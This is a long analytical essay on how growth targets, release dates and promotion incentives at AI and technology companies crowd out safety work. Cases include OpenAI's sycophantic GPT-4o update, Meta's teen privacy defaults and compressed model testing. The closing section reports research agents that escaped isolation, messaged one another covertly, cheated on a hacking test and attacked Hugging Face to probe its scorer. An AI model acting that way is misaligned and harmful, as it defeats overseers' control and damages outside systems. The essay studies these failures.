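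Workers help to hide the problem. Engineers at one company called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", because everyone overstated their progress and hoped that someone else's faults would come out first. Promotions entrench the habit, because rescuing a failing project is more visible than keeping one from failing. One project leader told Repenning and Sterman that he had risen through such rescues. Over time, people like him fill the senior posts and tend to favour others like themselves.

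The account is based on more than a dozen case studies in industries including cars, semiconductors, chemicals and oil. It grew out of two improvement programmes at a large carmaker, and Repenning and Sterman say they saw the same dynamics in almost every organisation they studied. In 1991, the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10 to 30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its plants ran 10 to 15% less of the time. Its mechanics were so busy repairing breakdowns that they had little time to prevent them.

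Du Pont developed a game in which staff ran a simulated plant and saw planned maintenance raise costs before it lowered them. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at the plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that hadn't. The plants that adopted it may also have had better managers, so the programme may not account for the whole difference.

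BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the same methods in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. The refinery was also under threat of closure for part of that time, which gave the staff who stayed another reason to change how they worked. One team stopped the refinery from burning off butane, a repair that took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. Some of the team had known about the waste for eight years and could have stopped it at any point.

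Prevention work can also lose staff because it succeeds. A member of the Du Pont team predicted that once the problems became rarer, managers would take people off the work and the problems would return. Later cost-cutting across the company did weaken the programme.

Some work at AI companies closely resembles factory maintenance. When Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, the unvetted ones built up much like overdue repairs. Neglected maintenance eventually lowers a factory's output, the figure its managers watch most closely. But if a neglected safety check harms only people outside an AI company, the company's output may never fall, and managers would see no reason in the figures to change what they are doing. The capability trap therefore probably explains neglected infrastructure in AI companies better than it explains neglected harm to the public.

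### What responsible-AI staff reported

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners at technology companies whose jobs included projects on the fairness or accountability of machine learning. The most common problems were a lack of accountability, poorly informed trade-offs with performance, and misaligned incentives. Decision-makers tended to act only under outside pressure. Company-wide frameworks and metrics for responsible AI were starting to appear but were not yet widespread. Interviewees hoped that companies would one day count their effect on society as part of their results. Participants in a later workshop recommended letting people at several levels veto a project.

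*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) reports a qualitative study of AI ethics workers in companies that put products and their performance metrics first. The workers had little formal authority and had to rely on personal influence to change anything, often at considerable personal risk. The risks could be greatest for people from marginalised groups. The companies had ethics policies, but these were poorly connected to what product teams did.

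Both studies fit the second premise, and the later one connects the neglect directly to product metrics. But both rely on accounts from people whose proposals met resistance. A product manager who turned down a proposal might have said that it was vague or wouldn't have worked. Much of the work also concerned fairness in ordinary products, before AI companies had safety teams of their present size. An ethics worker with no formal authority was in a very different position from the security team that directed Anthropic's company-wide drive in 2026. The studies show that the problem existed in technology companies, but they can't show how large it is in today's AI developers.

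In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied why organisations abandon AI systems or decide not to build them. They reviewed academic work, journalism and industry reports, then examined real cases from a database of AI incidents and a survey of practitioners. They identified six kinds of reason, including ethical concerns, lack of money or expertise, technical difficulties, legal worries and changes in company priorities. The cases showed that organisations often stopped for reasons unrelated to ethics.

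This evidence is indirect, because abandoning a system is a much bigger step than making it safer. It does suggest that someone who wants to stop a risky project may do better to cite its cost or poor performance than the harm it could do. One would expect this if managers find measured objections easier to act on, but also if most abandoned projects were bad investments.

### Conscience, judgement, reputation and shares

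Many people join AI companies because they want the technology to be safe, and they do safety work that no one rewards. Conscience should weaken the displacement but may not prevent it. Suppose the engineer in the example gets personal satisfaction from safety work, worth 4 units an hour at first and declining by 1 unit with each hour she does. With no bonus for benchmark work, she spends four hours a day on safety and six on the benchmark. With a bonus of 2 units an hour, she spends two hours on safety and ten on the benchmark. With a bonus of 4, she stops doing safety work, though she cares about it as much as before, because even the first hour would give her no more satisfaction than the bonus she would give up.

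Conscience can also make people speak up. Rakova and colleagues describe "tempered radicals", employees who slowly change a company through small, persistent steps. Their efforts depend on someone with authority listening. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring evidently took safety seriously, but the tests went ahead.

Managers' judgement is a better answer to the second premise, because a good manager knows things that the metrics leave out. *On the folly of hoping for A* argues that researchers came to treat incentive pay as the whole reward system and ignored the other ways companies influence behaviour. A manager can praise an engineer who delays a release for a good reason, or promote her despite a missed target. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, go further and defend the practice that Kerr called a folly.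 They argue that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that it can then be wise to reward one while hoping for the other.

An AI company could defend rewarding its product teams for releases by pointing to its separate staff and firm rules for safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom give this arrangement some support. In their model, an employer does better by giving easily measured tasks to one employee, with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weak ones. The employer also does better by using rules instead of rewards where performance is hard to measure. On this view, the product team's bonuses don't influence a safety team that has its own budget and goals.

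But the product engineers still have to act on what the safety team finds, which takes time from the work that earns their rewards. A company also cannot always separate the tasks. The engineer who builds a training environment also decides how carefully to check it, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's factory worker can always work faster by taking less care. And a manager's judgement depends on good information. In the companies that Repenning and Sterman studied, pressure to meet targets led engineers to hide problems that their managers needed to know about.

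Companies have a reason to do safety work that no internal metric records, since customers may leave after a scandal. This incentive is strongest for faults that customers notice and can trace to one company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that market forces give companies a reason to take care over small risks and accidents involving their own products, but too little reason to prevent catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders. A disaster comparable to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the reputation of the whole AI industry, so the developer at fault would bear only part of that damage and careful developers would suffer too. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and argues for compulsory insurance, so he has an interest in finding the market inadequate, but the argument about shared reputation doesn't depend on that interest.

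Shares that employees must hold for years seem to solve the problem more directly, because the shares' value should reflect damage that appears long after a release. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of ownership supports this idea, since people who own an asset have a reason to look after it even if nobody can measure how well they do so. In fast food, franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while the managers of company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit incentives based on sales or profit. In the model, a company can safely give franchisees a strong incentive to sell because they also own much of the restaurant's long-term value.

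An employee of a large AI company owns very little of the company her safety work protects. If she holds 0.001% of a company worth $1 trillion, her shares are worth $10 million. If a month of her safety work spares the company an expected loss of $100 million, her shares gain $1,000, which is unlikely to outweigh a promotion. A founder with 1% would gain $1 million from the same work, so shares give the people at the top a much stronger reason to care about long-term damage than they give the engineers who decide how thoroughly to check a training environment. Even a founder's incentive is limited, because shares can't fall below zero. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, its owners lose nothing more if it is ten times worse.

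## User growth and engagement targets

User metrics can influence decisions about how to train a model and whether to release it. OpenAI can train ChatGPT to give more answers like those that users mark with a thumbs-up. Managers also have a reason to release a new version if trial users like it and keep coming back.

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to begin tracking how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial at the time. Until then, OpenAI had cared about whether its researchers' demonstrations impressed people, and colleagues asked why it would matter if people used the product. OpenAI now calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson said that the company tracks whether users return because this shows that they find ChatGPT useful.

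User return rates reveal most chatbot faults. If a chatbot writes broken code, people notice and leave, so the rate falls. But return rates don't reveal faults that people enjoy. Someone who hears that a bad business plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up and come back the next day, and the flattery then registers as a success in both the ratings and the return rate.

### How approval enters training and testing

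Suppose OpenAI rates each answer in training on only two signals, quality and user approval, and a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. The weight engineers give to approval determines which answer gets the higher combined rating.

| Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---:|---:|
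| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The flattering answer scores higher than the candid one once approval carries more than a quarter of the weight. If engineers start with a weight of 0.1 and test two adjustments that each add 0.1, training still favours the candid answer with either adjustment alone, but using both raises the weight to 0.3, and training then favours the flattering answer.

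OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

An A/B test is a poor way to catch flattery, because trial users probably like it as much as the users whose ratings shaped the model. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a review of the GPT-4o case, cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models that predict people's preferences often ranked a convincing answer that affirmed a common misconception above a more accurate one. A company that relies on approval in both training and testing is therefore likely to miss any fault that people like.

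Rare harm is hard to detect in an A/B test even when it drives people away. After August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a trial has 100,000 people on each of two versions, old and new, and about half of each group return the next day. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.2 percentage points between the groups' return rates. If the new version harmed 0.07% of its users and they all left, its return rate would fall by at most 0.07 points. The trial would need about four million people in each group to distinguish that fall from chance.

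Some of the people harmed used ChatGPT more, which would have raised the return rate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe users who came back every day for many hours as the chatbot confirmed their delusions. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely or troubled people may use a chatbot more, but it does mean OpenAI couldn't safely treat more use as a sign that users were better off.

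A longer trial would solve part of the problem. OpenAI said after the April update that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Over several months, some users would tire of constant praise and leave, but those who had become dependent on the chatbot would still look like loyal customers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

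In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received many puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked a few deputies to look into it. At the time, the company searched conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for signs of psychological distress.

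Meanwhile, engineers were preparing the next update to GPT-4o. The candidates that reached A/B testing included one that staff called HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it seemed off. It was too eager to keep a conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI's written rules already told its models not to be sycophantic, but its release checks did not include a test for it. Its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

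OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It expected the difference to be subtle, so it did not proactively announce what had changed, though Altman posted on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised absurd ideas. In one exchange that Georgetown Law describes, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of the user for speaking out.

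By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night, to reduce the flattery, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. When teams examined how they had trained HH, they found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

### Two accounts of why OpenAI released it

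OpenAI says mainly that it lacked the right tests. Its scores looked good, trial users seemed happy, and its A/B tests couldn't measure sycophancy in enough detail. It says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though some expert testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, drawing on their interviews with staff, describe a more specific warning and conclude that performance metrics took priority.

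The accounts disagree less than they seem to. OpenAI says it considered withholding the update because of the testers' doubts but went ahead because of positive signals from trial users. It calls this the wrong decision and has since promised to block launches over such doubts even when the metrics look good. The accounts still differ on how clear the warning was, but both could be accurate, since a team could have discussed sycophancy on Slack without including it in a formal test report.

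Missing tests are also only a partial explanation, because OpenAI chose which tests to build. It was already researching emotional reliance and mirroring, but hadn't made either part of its release process. It had also started work on a sycophancy test. If someone had asked for that test sooner and a manager had delayed it to meet a growth goal, the test would itself be a safety change that the goal discouraged, but no such request has become public.

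The release of HH meets all three conditions for strong evidence. Staff raised doubts beforehand, OpenAI could have kept the existing version, and the company says it went ahead because of users' reactions. This is the strongest case involving user metrics at an AI company because much of the evidence comes from the company's own account.

Growth targets may not explain the release of HH, because managers can use a metric as evidence without treating it as a target. The people who released HH may have believed that thousands of trial users were better judges of a chatbot than a few colleagues with a vague sense of unease. If so, they made an honest mistake about quality, and might have made it even if nobody had judged them on growth. The product team's reliance on return rates makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Georgetown Law asked in July 2025 who had authorised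 the release and what threshold the update had to meet. Without those answers, outsiders can't tell what the decision-makers stood to gain.

### An earlier decision to rely on user ratings

Staff had warned about the training method before April. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that OpenAI's shift away from professional evaluations and towards user feedback had helped make GPT-4o so sycophantic. The change also led to a large rise in daily active users on the company's internal dashboards, which one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump.

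In *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, ziyunli quotes passages from their article that give more detail. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and recorded which one they preferred. Staff called training on these choices "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily this way showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. Because the model was popular, engineers kept using the method in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

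This decision also seems to meet the three conditions. There was a warning, the company could have relied more on professional evaluators, and engineers continued because users liked the result. The evidence is weaker than for HH because it comes from unnamed people and OpenAI has not confirmed it. But the reported choice was harder to mistake for a judgement about quality, because the method did little for capability scores and a lot for daily use, so its defenders had to rely mainly on its popularity.

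### The return to GG

GG, the version that OpenAI restored in April, dated from late March. OpenAI described it as more balanced than HH. But after the failed release, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because the company didn't want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further.

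Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly acknowledged the fault at about the time the company decided not to go back to an older version. The reported reason for that decision was that the model would have become less capable in other subjects. The case comes close to meeting the standard, although it is unclear who gave that reason and whether Altman wrote his post before or after the decision. The obstacle at this stage was capability rather than user growth, because OpenAI had already withdrawn HH despite the case for keeping it to increase user growth.

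There was a reasonable case for keeping GG, because students and programmers used its new abilities and many would have been worse off with an older model. OpenAI could have served both groups by retraining GG with less weight on user approval. That would have taken time, and it isn't clear from the published accounts whether anyone proposed it. OpenAI released a new, less validating default model in August. In November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The reporters didn't say how many were using GG.

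### GPT-5 and "Code Orange"

The new default model, GPT-5, pushed back against delusional thinking. In October 2025, the charity Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared it with GPT-4o and found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. OpenAI also added alerts for parents and prompts to take breaks. The company made these safety changes while under pressure to grow.

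GPT-5's colder personality may have slowed ChatGPT's user growth. Some users found the model cold and felt that they had lost a friend. The Information reported that growth slowed after the launch, and that ChatGPT later reached 910 million weekly users when OpenAI's leaders had hoped for 1 billion by the end of 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) describes the billion users as a company target. The colder personality can't account for the whole slowdown, because users had also complained that GPT-5 was a smaller advance than they expected.

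OpenAI made concessions. It had planned to withdraw GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, but within days Altman promised to keep the older model available to paying customers. In mid-October he said that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues, so ChatGPT could be friendly again. Customers could now choose its personality.

That month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

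This is the clearest evidence that OpenAI had a growth target with a number and a date. It also shows that a senior manager saw the safer model as a commercial problem. A team proposing a safety change that autumn would have known that if it reduced daily users by 1%, the company would need about 6% growth from everything else to reach its goal.

But "Code Orange" doesn't meet the standard for a discouraged change, because nobody has identified a safety change that the company delayed or dropped to reach the 5% target. A friendlier chatbot also isn't necessarily more dangerous. Engineers can train a model to be warm and still disagree with a user's delusions, and OpenAI said its October update improved how ChatGPT handled distress.

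### The "code red" of December 2025

On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), citing people familiar with the memo, reported that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT while other projects waited. Fortune (2025) quotes the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, speaking on stage the following week about faster improvement in the areas the company had chosen to focus on. OpenAI responded publicly in posts by Turley, who wrote that the company wanted to keep growing and make ChatGPT "feel even more intuitive and personal", according to Axios' *The 3 things keeping OpenAI's Sam Altman up at night* (2025).

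These sources show that growth was one aim of the push. Schechner and colleagues quote Altman as asking for "better use of user signals", the kind of training data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. They report that Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of the method and could now enjoy its benefits. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, reports that the memo also set a goal of topping LM Arena, a public ranking in which people choose between two models' answers to the same prompt.

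OpenAI kept using such signals after the April failure. According to GPT-5's launch announcement, OpenAI trained the part of the system that chooses which model answers a question on users' preferences, when users switched models, and measured correctness. User ratings can be useful in training when other signals balance them. The danger in the December memo was that staff would give user ratings more weight while under time pressure and thinking about a rival's recent success.

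But by then OpenAI had added tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance, so staff were better able to detect the fault than in April. The reports list advertising, AI agents and the Sora video generator among the projects Altman postponed, but they don't mention safety work. There is also no published warning about a specific later release. The episode shows that OpenAI returned to a risky method for the sake of growth, but not that it gave up a safety change to do so.

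OpenAI's leaders later told investors that growth had recovered in 2026 and credited the warmer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 updates, which also handled workplace tasks better. They have an incentive to give investors a favorable explanation. If they believe this one, they have learned that warmth brings users back, and the next team to propose a less warm model will have to argue against that experience.

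Some later changes reduced behavior that could prolong conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default, and Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that it asked fewer unnecessary follow-up questions in casual conversations. The Model Behavior team had complained that HH was too eager to keep conversations going, and a company trying to maximize chat time would have had a reason to keep those questions. Removing them may also have pleased users who found them annoying, so it isn't clear that OpenAI gave anything up.

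### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI finally set 13 February 2026 as the date for withdrawing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Devoted users begged Altman to keep it, and thousands of messages about it filled the chat during his appearance on a live podcast. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that some users set up their own copies through OpenAI's interface for software developers. OpenAI went ahead despite the protests.

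By then, the company said, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts this at about 100,000 people, using an estimate of 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that there were hundreds of millions of daily users, which would make the number several times larger. Under either estimate, OpenAI would have lost a fiftieth of the growth it had sought in October if all of these people had left.

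OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025. Altman gave way to protests and said the company would decide when to withdraw the model by watching how many people used it, so the timing openly depended on a user metric. But the eventual retirement is weak evidence for the argument, because companies routinely withdraw old models that few people use, and OpenAI did not present this retirement mainly as a safety change. It also does not show that OpenAI would accept a large loss of users for the sake of safety, because the loss had become very small by then.

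### Private accounts for teenagers at Meta

Social media companies faced similar choices years earlier. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses recommendation systems to choose what each person sees. It has long tracked engagement, meaning how much people use its apps. Lawsuits have since made some of its internal discussions public.

Meta considered whether to make teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default, which would make it harder for adult strangers to contact them. According to The Western Journal, which relays a court filing against Meta and reporting by TIME, the company determined in 2020 that it could lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year by making the change. An employee warned of "a potentially untenable problem with engagement and growth". The filing also alleges that Meta knew the change would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day.

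Over a year, that is nearly 2 billion unwanted interactions, or about 1,300 for each teenager Meta expected to lose. Some of these contacts were probably trivial and others dangerous, so the ratio doesn't show whether the change was worth making. But the case does weaken the part of the general argument that blames a lack of measurements. OpenAI had no figure for the harm that HH might do, and a manager could blame that. If the filing is accurate, Meta had measured the benefit of its safety change and still hesitated. Measuring harm may not help much if executives judge people on growth alone.

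Meta said that such allegations rely on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions", according to KOAA. Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) says that in 2021 the company announced private accounts by default for new users under 16 in the United States, and under 18 in some countries. It encouraged younger teenagers who already had accounts to switch, and in 2024 it introduced Teen Accounts, which have built-in limits on who can contact them. The filing says the move to private accounts came about five years after Meta began to consider the problem, apparently referring to the 2024 change. By Meta's dates, new users got private accounts by default within about a year of the 2020 estimate, while existing users had to switch themselves.

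The case meets two of the conditions fairly well. Staff had described the problem, and Meta's later changes show the alternative was feasible. The reason for the delay is less certain. The employee predicted a loss of engagement, but that doesn't prove the executives who made the decision acted on the prediction, and the plaintiffs chose which documents to quote. A full record might show other reasons, such as technical work or doubts about how well the setting would protect anyone.

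A company can also add a safety feature with little effect on engagement by asking existing users to opt in. In 2021, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that more than 90% of teenagers who set a certain reminder kept it on. Evidence at a trial in August 2026 showed that only 1 or 2% of accounts had adopted it, according to SBS. At those rates, perhaps 10 to 20 of every 1,000 accounts used the reminder, and 9 to 18 kept it on. Mosseri called the low use disappointing and said that Meta later turned such features on by default in Teen Accounts.

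That trial was part of a much larger legal fight. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their apps and awarded a young woman $6 million, of which Meta owed 70%, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Her case focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the judge refused to overturn the verdict and that Meta appealed in July. Meta says that teenage mental health is too complex to link to a single app. It is also challenging $942 million in New Mexico judgments over harm to children, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026).

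In August, days into a federal trial, Meta settled with most American states without admitting wrongdoing. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) initially put the settlement at $17 billion, and later reports put it at $18 billion or slightly more. Thousands of other cases remain. At the end of October, Meta settled with two teenagers whose claims were about to go to trial in Los Angeles, leaving Snapchat's owner, Snap, as the only defendant there, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026).

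Meta's settlement with the states requires changes that are likely to reduce engagement. If a court approves it, teenagers in the participating states will have a default limit of two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook, which only a parent can lift, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., with some exceptions for messages. DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement* reports that the states had argued for penalties of up to hundreds of billions of dollars. Meta had offered teenagers optional time limits since 2023, but it agreed to make strict ones the default only when refusing could have cost it far more than the lost engagement.

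## Release dates and shortened testing

A fixed release date limits how long testers have to look for faults, which makes every kind of fault harder to find, including those that users would hate. Testing tends to lose the most time when a project runs late, because most of it can't start until the model is finished. By then, if nobody moves the date, testing is the only stage left to shorten.

### How an overrun cuts testing

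Suppose an AI company plans to spend 18 weeks developing a model and 8 weeks testing it, with release at the end of week 26. If development takes 24 weeks and the company keeps the release date, the testers have 2 weeks.

Suppose also that the model has a serious fault, and that each week the testers have a 39% chance of finding it if they haven't already. The probability that they find it within *T* weeks is then 1 − 0.61ᵀ, which is 98% for 8 weeks and 63% for 2 weeks. Cutting testing from 8 weeks to 2 therefore raises the chance of missing the fault about twentyfold, from about 2% to 37%.

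| Weeks of testing | Chance of finding the fault | Points lost by cutting the latest week |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 98.2% | |
| 7 | 97.0% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 95.0% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 91.8% | 3.2 |
| 4 | 86.5% | 5.3 |
| 3 | 77.7% | 8.8 |
| 2 | 63.2% | 14.5 |

Managers often learn about an overrun one week at a time. The first week they cut from testing lowers the chance of finding the fault by only 1.2 percentage points, which may seem acceptable if it keeps the release on schedule. The sixth lowers it by 14.5 points, but by then the managers have agreed to the same request five times without seeing anything go wrong.

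Testers also have to find a fault early enough for engineers to fix it. If a repair takes three weeks, engineers can fix anything the testers find in the first five weeks of the original plan, which gives a 92% chance of a repair before release. Two weeks of testing is too short for such a repair, so even if the testers find the fault, the company must either miss its release date or release a model it knows is faulty.

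A company can make up for lost weeks by testing more intensively. In the example, two weeks of testing at four times the usual rate would be as likely to find the fault as eight weeks of ordinary testing. This works for tests that can run at the same time, such as thousands of automated conversations. More intensive testing can't replace the lost weeks when harm takes months to develop, as with a user's growing dependence on a chatbot, or when testers need to study one result before designing the next test.

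A shorter test can also be the right choice. If the company thinks there is a one in five chance that the model has such a fault, six more weeks of testing raise the chance of catching one by 7 percentage points (a fifth of 35). The wait is worthwhile only if the fault would do more than about 14 times as much damage as the delay. If eight weeks of testing were worth waiting for when the company made its plan, they still are after development runs late, unless delay would now do more damage or the staff have learned something reassuring about the model.

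### Hurried tests since 2024

The Washington Post, citing OpenAI employees, reported in July 2024 that the company had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to launch the model on time in May. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners on safety, but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

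In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to assess its newest models, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months. One of those testers said that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient. That may be true and would justify some shortening, but automated tests are mainly designed to find faults that people have already thought of.

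In July 2026, outside testers still complained that they had too little time to study models before release. Some had days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits. If such limits halved weekly testing in the example, the chance of finding the fault in two weeks would fall from 63% to 39%.

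Testers' difficulties have other causes besides release dates. Larger tests use more computing power, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. He thought this led to the short testing periods and limited access. A tester who depends on a company's goodwill can't easily insist that it postpone a launch.

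David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches at OpenAI, resigned and criticized the company more broadly in The Atlantic in October 2026. He wrote that it "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson saw more launches from the inside than almost any other critic, but his remark is a judgement of the company's culture, not an example of a test that a deadline shortened.

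### The warnings about monitoring

The New York Times described emails in which two OpenAI employees warned about poor monitoring, and executives responded by citing release dates. In this case, the release dates affected the precautions staff took during tests as well as the time available for testing.

The two employees said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months and had asked about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. They said the company dismissed these questions or acted on them too slowly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions about security, but the newspaper doesn't name the executives who answered the emails.

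Other evidence suggests that OpenAI neglected security even when no release date was involved. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, the Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chats on a compromised device. The report made no progress until one of the foundation's analysts contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. If security was generally a low priority, a later release date might not have led executives to improve the monitoring.

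OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had internal channels for safety concerns and had acted immediately on the flaws outside researchers reported. He also said it had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing. In the comments The New York Times printed, he didn't dispute that executives had cited release dates. The newspaper disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

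### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents, copies of a model that act on their own to complete a task, began to misuse an internal store of software packages. The agents left messages there for one another and used it to reach the internet, although OpenAI had meant to keep many of them isolated.

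An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the store and caused an outage. The security team closed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the store, and the company resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. But the leaders responsible for this response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

By 8 July, the agents had found new ways to communicate and get online. They were taking ExploitGym, the hacking test with many tasks that no model had solved, and some looked for help on other companies' systems. The break-in at Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, as summarised in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

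The agents could already produce the answers without solving the tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, in case it could detect their cheating. The version OpenAI used did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. A monitoring alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and on 20 July they found that their own agents were responsible. OpenAI later admitted that, in hindsight, some early signs could have prompted a quicker response.

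### Did the schedule cause it?

The published evidence shows that employees warned of poor monitoring, that executives cited release dates in reply, and that monitoring later failed to reveal a serious break-in for about a week. It doesn't show that the release schedule caused the break-in. The schedule caused it only if granting the employees' request would have led to monitoring that covered these tests and raised an alarm in time. An alarm within three days of 8 July would have come before the main attack on Hugging Face.

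OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage, so that model had no release date. Release schedules could still have had an indirect effect, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, also took part. The company runs such tests partly to decide what safeguards a released model needs, and executives who wanted those results quickly might have resisted anything that slowed the whole testing programme.

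OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a habit of cheating that training had reinforced, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt goals from other agents. A later release date wouldn't have removed any of these by itself, though staff with more time might have noticed them. A company with no deadlines could also have failed to connect the May observations with the July outage.

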